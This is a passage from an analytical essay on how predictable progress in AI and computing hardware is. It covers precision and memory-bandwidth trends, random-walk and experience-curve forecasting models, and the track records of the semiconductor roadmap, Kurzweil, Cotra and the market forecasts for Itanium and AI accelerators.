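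Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that Tensor Cores and similar units made 16-bit arithmetic about eight times as fast, on average, as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip. 32-bit speed had doubled every 2.3 years for almost two decades, so this gain was equal to about seven years of progress at that rate. A forecaster who extended the 32-bit trend in 2015 would have predicted 32-bit speed well but greatly underestimated the speed available to AI developers a few years later.

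In past cycles, new number formats took three to four years to come into widespread use, according to Epoch AI, so users benefited later than the hardware specifications suggest. Actual computing speed may therefore have grown more smoothly than peak speed, though nobody seems to have measured it over the whole period.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promoted a much faster trend, known as Huang's law. In one version, GPUs become 25 times as fast every five years. He presented another in 2024, in which Nvidia's chips had become 1,000 times as fast in eight years, doubling in speed every 0.8 years. He compared the P100, at 19 trillion operations per second, with the B200, at 20,000 trillion.

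The P100 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they involve zeros. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about four, and skipping zeros accounts for another factor of two. Without these two factors, the increase is about 130-fold, or a doubling every 1.1 years. That is still very fast, but it includes gains from the Tensor Cores and from Nvidia's recent decision to join two pieces of silicon into one GPU.

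Extending Huang's law requires assuming that precision will keep falling, but a chip that already uses 4-bit numbers can halve their width only twice more before reaching a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that even the slower trends they report will continue, because so many of the gains came from lower precision and larger assemblies of silicon.

Subtracting every one-time gain would be too pessimistic, though. The transistor was also a one-time gain, and others followed it. Lower precision differs from most of them because its limit is easy to see in advance.

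### Memory has not kept up

Arithmetic speed has grown much faster than the speed at which memory supplies numbers. From 2007 to 2025, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best GPU grew 6,400-fold, while its memory bandwidth grew only 100-fold. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the 2007 GPU had to perform about 18 operations on every 32-bit number it fetched from memory, while the 2025 GPU has to perform nearly 600 on every 16-bit number.

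Large matrix multiplications easily meet this requirement, but generating text for one user falls far short of it, because the chip uses each weight only once per fetch. The 100-fold trend is therefore the relevant one for that task. Companies serve many users at the same time so that the chip uses each weight more times per fetch, but this doesn't make the answers arrive faster for any one user.

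Forecasting "AI chip speed" therefore requires several separate forecasts. If arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth keep growing at the rates for the best GPUs, in ten years arithmetic will be about 190 times as fast and bandwidth about 13 times as high. Programs limited by memory bandwidth would speed up only by the smaller factor, unless engineers redesign the programs or the chips. But including memory in a measure doesn't always lower its growth rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents recently grew faster than its 8-bit computing power, as measured by an index that also includes memory and communication between chips.

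### Choosing the measure afterwards

A trend can look smooth partly because people chose the measure after they knew what had happened. In the 1930s the obvious measure of a calculating machine was how fast it could add, since nearly all commercial machines only added. Nordhaus changes the measure whenever computers take on new kinds of work. He uses addition speed for the early machines, formulas that include memory for the first computers, and tests with programs such as chess and image recognition for recent ones. That is sensible for a historian, but a forecaster has to choose a measure without knowing what work computers will do.

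Nordhaus checked whether linking these measures had distorted the result. A colleague timed a personal computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, the kind of sums a clerk might do. By this test the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion in Nordhaus's index. The close match supports the long series, at least for simple arithmetic.

Over shorter periods, the choice of measure makes a larger difference. Nordhaus compared two standard tests on the same 30 personal computers, released over 11 months in 1998 and 1999. One showed performance per dollar improving by 24% a year and the other by 38%, and the organizations behind the tests couldn't explain why. The US government's price index for personal computers fell by 29% a year from 1990 to 2004, about half the rate at which Nordhaus's cost of computing fell from 1990 to 2002. He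 attributes part of that gap to things other than the processor, such as disk drives, ports and assembly, whose prices didn't fall as fast. In late 2005, for example, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 processor.

Measures that stop improving also tend to drop out of use. People often compared computers by clock speed until it stalled, and few now use it to describe progress. AI developers hardly noticed when Nvidia's GPUs began to get slower at 64-bit arithmetic, because they had moved to arithmetic with fewer bits. Someone who looks only at today's preferred measures will therefore find mostly trends that haven't broken yet.

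The same problem affects comparisons between current chips. *Chip performance per dollar* rates chips by operations times bits, as the US export controls do. Nvidia's B300 scores 56,000, but that is based on 4-bit numbers. For a developer who needs 8-bit numbers, the score would be about a third lower, at 36,000.

### What the trend says about the winning chip

A trend line through the best chips of each period is usually smoother than the trend for any one type of chip, because it switches to whichever type is ahead. When CPU progress slowed after 2005, GPUs took over much of the work that could run in parallel, and broader measures of computing cost continued to fall. The overall trend did not help predict this shift, so someone who extrapolated it in 2005 could have been right about the pace of progress but wrong to expect it to come from faster CPUs.

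There are also good reasons for rival chips to improve at similar rates. Rahman attributes the growth in AI hardware to higher transistor counts and other manufacturing advances, and to designs specialized for AI. Any designer who can pay for the manufacturing advances can use them. The trend therefore depends less on the GPU, but a manufacturing problem would slow every type of chip at once, and switching between types would not help much.

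Average price-performance can still change when buyers switch chips. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and the GB300 offered 2.3 times as much. If buyers had moved half of the $32 billion they spent on GB300s that quarter to the TPU at those prices, average price-performance would have been about 41% higher, which is most of a year's normal growth, without any improvement in either chip.

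Much of this difference comes from profit margins, because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the GB300 at what customers pay Nvidia. An outside buyer would pay more for TPUs and so gain less from them. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its own prices by a quarter, its customers would get a third more computing per dollar from the same chips. The growth of price-performance over the next few years therefore depends partly on how well Nvidia holds on to its customers, even if the technology improves at the usual pace.

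## How well do past data predict the rate of progress?

A trend line fitted to past data looks more accurate than a forecast made at the time would have been, because whoever draws the line has already seen the outcome. A hindcast avoids this by forecasting a past period using only the data available before it. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran thousands of hindcasts on technologies ranging from transistors to beer. They also derived a formula for how large the errors should be, which lets a forecaster attach a range to a forecast.

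### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond treat the cost of a technology as a random walk, like A's lead in Arthur's model, except that this walk has a slope. If $y_t$ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year $t$, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the drift, the average change per year. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year. The shock $n_t$ is a random number that averages zero, and its standard deviation, $K$, measures how erratic progress is.

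In a random walk, the effects of a shock never fade. Solar power had become more expensive in the years before 2009, partly because materials had. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) extended an ordinary trend line, so its forecast drops sharply in the first year to rejoin the line. A random-walk forecast would have started from the higher price and fallen from there. Farmer and Lafond found that random-walk forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

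To make such a forecast, one averages the last $m$ yearly changes to estimate the drift, then extends it $\tau$ years ahead from the latest cost. This can go wrong in two ways. Each future year brings a new shock with variance $K^2$, and the variances of independent shocks add up, which gives $\tau K^2$. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong. An average of $m$ changes has variance $K^2/m$, and extending it over $\tau$ years multiplies the mistake by $\tau$ and its variance by $\tau^2$. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the error in the logarithm of the cost, its expected square is

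$$E[\mathcal{E}^2] = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

More data reduce the $\tau^2/m$ term but not the $\tau$ term, so even a forecaster who knew the drift exactly would make larger errors at longer horizons. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover.

Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.50 and a $K$ of 0.24 for the cost of a transistor. Suppose a forecaster has data on 20 yearly changes. Over five years the logarithm of the cost should fall by 2.5, so the cost should fall to $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%, of today's. The term in brackets is 5 + 25/20 = 6.25, so the standard deviation of the error is 0.24 × √6.25 = 0.60. The 95% range extends about 2.09 standard deviations either way, slightly more than the usual 1.96 because the forecaster has to estimate $K$ too. That is 1.26 in the logarithm, or a factor of about 3.5 in the cost.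 The cost in five years should therefore be between 2% and 29% of today's.

After ten years, the expected cost is about 0.7% of today's. The term in brackets rises to 15, and the range widens to a factor of about 7 either way, from 0.1% to 5% of today's cost.

### Thousands of hindcasts

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose fall in cost was unlikely to be due to chance. For every possible past year, they estimated the drift from only the five most recent yearly changes and forecast every later year in the data. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which they used the 6,391 that were for no more than 20 years ahead. They divided each error by its technology's own $K$ so that they could compare errors across technologies as different as transistors and beer.

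The errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. One reason is that shocks aren't independent, since a year of unusually slow progress tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a term that carries part of each year's shock over into the next, and found that the model matched the errors best when this part was 0.63. When they divided the errors by the sizes the new model predicts, the results for all technologies and periods fell close to a single bell-shaped curve, as they should if the model is right.

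Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit the errors, so some of this agreement was guaranteed. It is still impressive that one number works for 20 different forecast lengths and also gives the right share of large and small errors. But when they estimated the carry-over directly from each technology's costs, it averaged only about 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors. Something else, such as drifts that change over time, may be adding to them. They say that their data series are too short to settle whether the model is correct.

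The correction makes a large difference to the ranges. The table also includes DRAM, the ordinary memory chips that manufacturers stack to make high-bandwidth memory. Its drift is −0.45, close to the transistor's, but its $K$ is 0.38. All the ranges assume 20 yearly changes of data:

| Forecast | Simple formula | With carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor, 5 years | Factor of 3.5 | Factor of 5 |
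| Transistor, 10 years | Factor of 7 | Factor of 14 |
| DRAM, 5 years | Factor of 7 | Factor of 13 |
| DRAM, 10 years | Factor of 22 | Factor of 60 |

Transistor costs fall so fast that a factor of 14 equals only about five years of progress. Transistors could reach the cost predicted for ten years from now after five years, or after 15. For DRAM, the ten-year range runs from about 0.02% of today's cost to nearly 70%, so it barely rules out a decade of very slow progress.

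These forecasts also give the median cost, which half of the possible outcomes exceed. The average is higher, because a cost 14 times the median raises the average much more than a cost one-fourteenth of the median lowers it. In the ten-year transistor example, the average is about 1.5% of today's cost, or twice the median. *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* found this problem in an earlier test on historical data. Its forecasts had little bias when costs were measured in logarithms, but they overestimated the savings in money.

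The same method gives a rough range for AI chips. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, the cost of a calculation has a drift of −0.28. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically, and their fitted line gives a $K$ of about 0.23 for that drift. With 18 yearly changes of data, a dollar should buy four times as much computing in five years, give or take a factor of 5, so the result could be anywhere from slightly worse than today to 20 times better. Experience with other technologies suggests this range, but it is probably too wide for Nvidia's data-center GPUs, whose speeds have followed a fairly smooth curve.

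### Time or experience?

These forecasts assume that costs fall with time whatever manufacturers do, which researchers in this field call a generalized Moore's law. The main alternative is the experience curve, or Wright's law, in which the unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Theodore Wright described the pattern in airplane manufacturing in 1936. If $x$ is the logarithm of cumulative production, then

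$$y = y_0 + \omega x$$

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimate in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that $\omega$ is −0.849 for transistors. At that value, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the unit cost by 44% ($2^{-0.849} \approx 0.56$).

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas by hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies. The experience curve was the most accurate, and the time trend was nearly as accurate. A formula combining them fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so how erratic a technology is matters more to a forecaster than which formula to use.

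Lafond, Bailey and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with the random-walk method. They gave the experience curve an advantage by using actual production figures for the forecast years, but it was still only slightly more accurate than the time trend. When one method's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

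The reason is that production usually grows exponentially. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by a constant $r$ each year, then the experience curve makes the logarithm of the cost change by $\omega r$ each year. This is a time trend with a drift of

$$\mu = \omega r$$

For transistors, $r$ is 0.582, or growth of 79% a year. The formula gives −0.849 × 0.582 = −0.494, close to the −0.498 that Lafond, Bailey and colleagues measured. A bad year for sales has little effect on the match because cumulative production includes all earlier years.

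The two laws give different forecasts if production growth changes suddenly, as it may have for AI chips. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to tell which law predicts better when this happens. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in normal markets, because lower costs increase sales and higher sales also reduce costs.

The Second World War offers a better test, because the number of weapons the United States made depended more on the fighting than on their price. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses monthly figures on ships, aircraft and vehicles, along with costs for more than 500 military products. For example, production of Ford's M-20 armored car started in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the next spring, but the labor needed per car kept falling. Across the paper's three datasets,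 a time trend accounted for 33%, 54% and 60% of the fall in costs, and experience accounted for most of the rest.

The authors conclude that time and experience mattered about equally. The result may not apply to chips, because wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers, while chipmakers regularly replace theirs. The effect of experience also differed greatly between products.

The difference between the laws can be large. The table applies the transistor figures to three possible futures and gives the cost after three years as a share of today's. The last column assumes that time and experience each contribute half of the usual decline:

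| Cumulative production | Time trend | Experience curve | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 79% a year | 22% | 23% | 23% |
| Triples every year | 22% | 6% | 12% |
| Doubles once in three years | 22% | 56% | 35% |

If experience matters, the cost of chips should fall faster than the old trend suggests during an AI boom, and more slowly during a bust. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that successful technologies eventually saturate their markets. Production then grows more slowly, which under the experience curve slows progress too.

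Applying the curve to AI also requires deciding which chips' production counts as experience. Suppose AI chips make up a tenth of all the chips ever made, and their cumulative production then grows tenfold while production of other chips stops. If only experience with AI chips lowers their cost, the transistor's $\omega$ implies a cost reduction of 86%. If experience with all chips lowers it, the reduction is only 42%, because total cumulative production has not quite doubled. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that defensible choices of this kind can change forecasts materially even when the learning rate stays the same.

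Competition between chip types also depends on whether they share an experience curve. If GPUs and TPUs each have their own, the type that sells more gets cheaper faster, which is one of the increasing returns that can lead to lock-in. If most of the learning happens in factories that make both, sales of either type also make the other cheaper.

Finally, forecasting cost with an experience curve requires a forecast of production, which can be very uncertain. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for forecasting how widely a technology will spread. The method's 90% range for the electricity that solar panels will supply in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16. If cumulative production varied that much for a technology with the transistor's $\omega$, the cost would vary by a factor of about 11, even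 without other sources of error. The hindcasts exclude this uncertainty in production because they used the true production figures. For someone who expects business as usual, the time trend is simpler and nearly as accurate.

### What the data leave out

The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil, gasoline, corn and nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. They chose which to drop using data from the whole period, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Much of the database also came from published experience curves, and people rarely publish one for a product that isn't improving. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues accept that their sample is probably strongly biased. Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the "vast majority" of technologies have stayed roughly constant.

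This would be a serious problem for someone forecasting a new technology, who can't yet know whether it will improve. It matters less for chips, which have improved for decades. But a technology that improved for ten years and then became more expensive for another ten could also fail the test for inclusion. The hindcasts therefore probably contain too few cases of progress stopping, the main risk for a forecaster of chips.

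Selection doesn't always make forecasts too optimistic. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 test on six energy technologies in which both time trends and experience curves tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

Another objection is that the data are old and mostly not about computing. Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, and the data for many of these end around 1970. Only transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes are electronic hardware. The sources for these date from 2009 or earlier, so they miss most of the slowdown that followed the end of Dennard scaling.

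Thompson and Spanuth's rates of 48% a year before that slowdown and 8% after it allow a rough check of whether the ranges would have covered it. Over five years, the faster rate gives a sevenfold improvement and the slower rate 1.5-fold, so a forecast based on the faster rate would have been too high by a factor of 4.8. This is outside the simple five-year range for transistors, a factor of 3.5, but just inside the corrected range of about 5.

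The speed-up that began around 1985 fits the ranges less well. Extending Nordhaus's trend gives a 44-fold error, far more than the corrected ten-year range of 14-fold. That error would fit within the range for DRAM, so the transistor's low $K$ may be a poor guide to computing as a whole. These two cases are well known because the trend changed, so they are weak evidence of how often the ranges fail. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a steadier case, in which researchers fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts up to 2014. Every later count up to 2018 fell within their predicted range, though transistor counts had kept growing even when processor speeds stalled.

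The method also assumes that the unit being measured stays the same. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is much the same as it was in 1960, but Nagy and colleagues note that a modern transistor may perform very differently from an early one. Farmer and Lafond argue that such changes add noise to their data, so forecasts with consistent units should do better than their hindcasts did.

However, each hindcast checks a forecast against the same measure it started from, so the errors don't include the risk of choosing the wrong measure. For example, the ranges don't include the gain from Tensor Cores, which a forecast of 32-bit speed would have missed.

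### Are historical accidents already in the errors?

Path dependence could widen the ranges further if an accident determines which of two designs wins and the designs improve at different rates. Suppose two kinds of chip each have an even chance of winning, and costs would fall by 44% a year with one and 34% with the other. In logarithms these are drifts of −0.58 and −0.42, which average the transistor's −0.50. After ten years, the winner's cost would be a factor of 2.2 above or below the average forecast. Adding this error to the others widens the ten-year range from a factor of 14 to about 22.

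The addition is justified only if the accident has not happened yet. Once a design has won, its rate of improvement appears in the data, and a forecaster who measures that rate doesn't need to know why the design won. Any effect luck had on past progress by making the GPU the leading AI chip is already included in the measured trend.

The hindcast errors also include the effects of many accidents that happened after the forecast date, such as design changes, price wars and shortages. Farmer and Lafond say that several of their series contain clear changes of trend, and these count toward the errors too. Widening the forecast range to allow for all future accidents would therefore count many of them twice.

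Farmer and Lafond's forecasts also became more accurate as they increased the number of yearly changes used from 4 to 16. Errors shrank by about as much as one would expect if each technology's rate of progress had stayed constant. If accidents kept changing the rate, older data would be misleading, and forecasts based on only the last few years would do best. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data to go beyond 16 yearly changes, so this is little evidence about changes that happen once in several decades.

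Lock-in to a design that then stops improving is one kind of historical accident that is mostly missing from the hindcasts, because technologies with that history tend to fail the test for inclusion. Nuclear power would be an example if Cowan was right that reactors better than the light-water design were possible.

The other is a switch to a different product. Most of the series follow a single product, such as DRAM, and would not show buyers leaving it for another, as many left CPUs for GPUs. Buyers usually switch because the new product is cheaper for their purpose, so forecasts that ignore switching will tend to underestimate how fast the cost of computing falls.

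## How have forecasts by experts and industry turned out?

Experts and companies have published forecasts about chip types, rates of improvement and sales. They have to decide what to measure, whereas a hindcast applies a fixed formula to a measure already chosen. Some forecasters can also influence the outcome.

### The semiconductor industry's roadmap

From the late 1990s until 2016, trade associations from the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan published the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Its tables forecast chip properties up to 15 years ahead. Kahng (2002) reproduces several of the tables from the 2001 edition.

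The roadmap's density forecasts were good. Density can be roughly estimated from the half-pitch, which is half the distance between the centers of neighboring wires. The roadmap forecast that the half-pitch of processors would shrink from 150 nanometers in 2001 to 22 in 2016, and Intel's best process in 2016 had a half-pitch of 26. Density is inversely proportional to the square of the half-pitch, so the roadmap forecast a 46-fold increase in density and overestimated the 2016 density by a factor of about 1.4. For memory chips, it also forecast a half-pitch of 22 nanometers, and Samsung reached about 18. The roadmap was less accurate about the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches it on and off. It forecast 9 nanometers for 2016, but Intel's gates were about 20 nanometers long.

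The clock speed forecasts failed badly after a good start:

| Year | 2001 roadmap | Highest speed Intel had reached in a desktop chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz | 2.0 GHz |
| 2002 | 2.3 GHz | 3.1 GHz |
| 2003 | 3.1 GHz | 3.2 GHz |
| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2005 | 5.2 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2007 | 6.7 GHz | 3.8 GHz |

Until 2004, the roadmap's clock-speed forecasts were either close or too low. According to Design And Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap*, the 1999 edition forecast 2.5 GHz for 2002, which was too low. After Dennard scaling ended, clock speeds fell short of the forecasts. In 2024 Intel's fastest desktop chip still peaked at 6.2 GHz, below the roadmap's figure for 2007. By 2013 the roadmap projected that clock speeds would rise by only 4% a year.

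Others made the same mistake. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, a textbook chapter written when the fastest chips ran slightly above 3 GHz, predicted 10 GHz within five years. It also says clock speeds were doubling every three years. That rate would give 9.5 GHz after five years, so the forecast is little more than an extension of the trend.

The roadmap's clock speed forecasts failed soon after 2004, even though its record up to then had been good. Physical reasoning was a better guide than that record. In 2001, Pat Gelsinger of Intel pointed out that if trends continued, chips would within a few years produce as much heat per square centimeter as a nuclear reactor.

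### How a roadmap can make itself true

Chipmakers and their suppliers helped make the density forecasts come true. A new process node needs better lithography machines, masks, light-sensitive coatings and wafers, which come from different companies. A supplier that finishes its part two years early has nobody to sell it to, and a two-year delay by one supplier holds up the others.

The roadmap gave chipmakers and their suppliers the same dates and specifications. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics & Glossary* (2000) explains that its shared tables synchronized the working groups that wrote the chapters, and the published tables could do the same for companies. If a maker of lithography machines believed that chipmakers would want 65-nanometer equipment in 2007, it had a reason to pay for the research, and chipmakers could then plan factories around that equipment. A chipmaker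 that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had to keep to it too or lose customers.

A shared roadmap works only if companies agree in advance on what they are improving and someone can supply the missing technology. No supplier could sell chipmakers a way to keep lowering the voltage without more leakage, so agreeing on a date for 6.7 GHz didn't help. Members used the roadmap to plan better versions of chips they already made. They couldn't use it to organize a move to neural networks on GPUs, which hardly anyone was considering in 2001, although GPUs later benefited from the same factories.

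The roadmap's accurate density forecasts are weaker evidence of predictability than they look, because the industry was trying to follow the roadmap. It's hard to say how much of the accuracy came from this coordination, since we can't observe how density would have changed without the roadmap.

### Kurzweil's computers

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, probably the best-known forecaster of computing power, predicted in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second in 2009. This was right if you count the graphics card. AMD's Radeon HD 4870, which cost $299 when it came out in 2008, could perform 1.2 trillion. The CPU in such a computer typically performed less than a tenth of that, so the forecast came true through a type of chip he hadn't singled out.

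Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 a $4,000 computer, in 1999 dollars, would match the human brain, which he estimated at 20 quadrillion calculations per second. The $4,000 was worth about $6,000 in 2019 dollars, enough for five of Nvidia's best gaming cards, which together could do about 550 trillion 16-bit operations per second. His forecast was therefore too high by a factor of nearly 40, or nine with 4-bit operations. He expected growth to speed up, and his forecasts for 2009 and 2019 imply that computing per dollar would double about every ten months between those years, but each doubling actually took two to three years.

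Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 and found 78% of them entirely correct, but self-grading is a poor test, and many of the predictions weren't about hardware. His 2005 book also includes a chart, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, whose notes cite the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) as the source for 2001 to 2016. The chart therefore repeats the roadmap's mistake, and counting the two separately would make experts look worse than they were.

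### Hardware prices in forecasts of AI

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report estimating when developers could afford enough computing to train "transformative" AI. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4×10¹⁷ operations in 2025, and that the cost of an operation would then halve every 2.5 years. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* called this rate too optimistic.

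Cotra's figure for 2025 was close. She based it on rental prices and assumed that chips would reach a third of their peak speed, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023). In October 2026, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour, according to an index of actual transactions (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). A third of an H100's peak 16-bit speed is about 330 trillion operations per second, so a dollar bought 4.3×10¹⁷ operations, or somewhat more per 2020 dollar. Newer chips offered better value than the H100.

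In 2022 Cotra raised the figure to 3.8×10¹⁸ operations per dollar, almost ten times as high. Hadshar lists three reasons: Nvidia's A100 was two to three times as powerful as the chip Cotra had used, large companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price, and developers had learned to keep chips busier. The new figure is about right for a company that owns its chips. A company that buys an H100 for $26,000 and runs it at half its peak speed for five years gets 3×10¹⁸ operations per dollar, before paying for electricity and the rest of the data center. A forecast of "operations per dollar" can therefore be off by a factor of ten just because its author and reader count different costs.

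Forecasters with good general records did worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier contests. About 30 of them answered the hardware question, and their median forecast for 2024 works out to 7×10¹⁷ operations per dollar. By early 2023 Epoch AI estimated that the best GPUs already offered six times as many operations per dollar. Hadshar found that some of the forecasters had used outdated data and so predicted that future computing would cost more than it already did. But the tournament asked about retail prices, which accounts for some of the difference from Cotra's figure.

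A third forecast, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), started from the H100, which offered 2.1 times as much computing per dollar as the A100 had about three years earlier. That is growth of 27% a year, or about 38-fold in 15 years, and the paper gave a range of 10- to 100-fold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected progress to slow because the H100 had only 50% more transistors per unit of area than the A100, each transistor cost slightly more, and clock speeds had little room to rise.

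Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year since 2023 has a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Even 36% a year would give a 100-fold increase in 15 years, the top of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range. But less than three of those years had passed by the end of 2025, and so far the difference is small:

| | Gain in computing per dollar, early 2023 to late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (27% a year) | 1.9-fold |
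| Cotra (doubling every 2.5 years) | 2.1-fold |
| Epoch AI's measurement | 2.5-fold |
| The same at 8-bit precision | about 2.1-fold |

The last row lowers the score of Nvidia's GB300 by a third. The GB300 accounted for more than half of the spending in the final quarter, and its high score comes from 4-bit arithmetic. For developers who need 8-bit numbers, both forecasts were about right.

The rental price of the same chip has fallen more slowly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found H100s for $4.76 an hour in May 2023 and assumed a price of $2.50 for very large customers. By October 2026, the price had fallen 42% from $4.76 to $2.74, or about 15% a year. EconoTimes also gives a median advertised price of $3.53 for that month, almost 30% higher, so even the current price of a three-year-old chip is uncertain.

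AI forecasts could be wrong even when their hardware price forecasts were right. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's report, found that the report's forecasts of hardware prices and spending were fairly close. But Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%, which compounds to an error of about 65-fold over five years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought human-level AI would need to become about 100,000 times cheaper to run, based on a high estimate of the brain's computing power. They considered that requirement uncertain by four orders of magnitude either way, so even a tenfold error in the hardware forecast would have been a minor part of the uncertainty.

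### Itanium and the demand for AI chips

Itanium was a new type of server processor that Intel developed with Hewlett-Packard and expected to replace the x86 design. In 2000, shortly before the first one went on sale, the market-research firm IDC forecast that sales of Itanium servers would reach $28 billion in 2004. They reached $1.4 billion, according to Neowin's *Intel misses Itanium sales mark by $26.6bn*. IDC had assumed a booming economy, flawless work by Intel and wide support for the chip.

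IDC lowered its forecasts for Itanium sales several times, but each new one still showed sales about to rise sharply. A chart in EE Journal (2011) begins with a forecast of about $37 billion for 2002. In January 2004, IDC cut its forecast again on the same day that an Intel executive said Itanium would eventually outsell Xeon, Intel's x86 server chip (The Register's *Intel and IDC at odds over Itanium's future* (2004)). IDC later expected the market to grow to about $6.6 billion, according to InternetNews' *Itanium on the Grow?*. Ten years after launch, sales had still not reached the level the first forecast gave for the first six months.

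Itanium ran existing x86 programs slowly, so customers had to rebuild their software to benefit from it. In 2003 AMD began selling the Opteron, a server chip that offered Itanium's main attraction, 64-bit computing, and also ran existing x86 programs at full speed. Intel copied the approach a year later.

The expectation that Itanium would win was partly self-fulfilling, because Hewlett-Packard, Compaq and Silicon Graphics all wound down their own processors in its favor. But AMD and the buyers of x86 servers, who had no part in that plan, decided the outcome.

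Forecasts of demand for AI chips, by contrast, have been too low, even from AMD, which had a commercial reason to make the market sound large. In June 2023 its chief executive, Lisa Su, expected the market for AI accelerators in data centers to grow from $30 billion that year to over $150 billion in 2027. Six months later she raised the figures to $45 billion for 2023 and $400 billion for 2027. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to $39 billion of spending in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. At a constant growth rate, Su's first forecast implies $67 billion for 2025, about a third of Epoch AI's estimate, and her second implies $134 billion.

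Spending on individual models surprised forecasters too. The superforecasters' median forecast for the computing cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Hadshar reports that developers had exceeded this by mid-2023. Cotra had assumed $1 billion for 2025.

The growth rate of chip sales is unstable. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but 2.5-fold a year after that. Someone who extended the 2023 rate over the next two years would have expected a 36-fold increase, when the actual increase was about sixfold.

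### Reviews of many forecasts

Several researchers have scored large sets of forecasts. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had described in a 1967 book as very likely by 2000. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was in the top two grades. About 45% of all the forecasts were accurate by this measure, including about 80% of those in computing and communication but less than about half in every other field.

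Albright attributes the successful forecasts to the steady fall in the cost of computing, which was already visible in 1967. But these forecasts contained little detail. One of the best-rated was "Pervasive business use of computers," which would have come true with any type of chip. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, adds that nobody recorded how obvious such predictions seemed to other experts in 1967. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts, and this was much too confident overall.

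Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked about 300 forecasts from many sources. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but the researchers couldn't tell why from their data. A follow-up with 1,055 forecasts also found that those about computing, autonomous systems and robotics were more accurate, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

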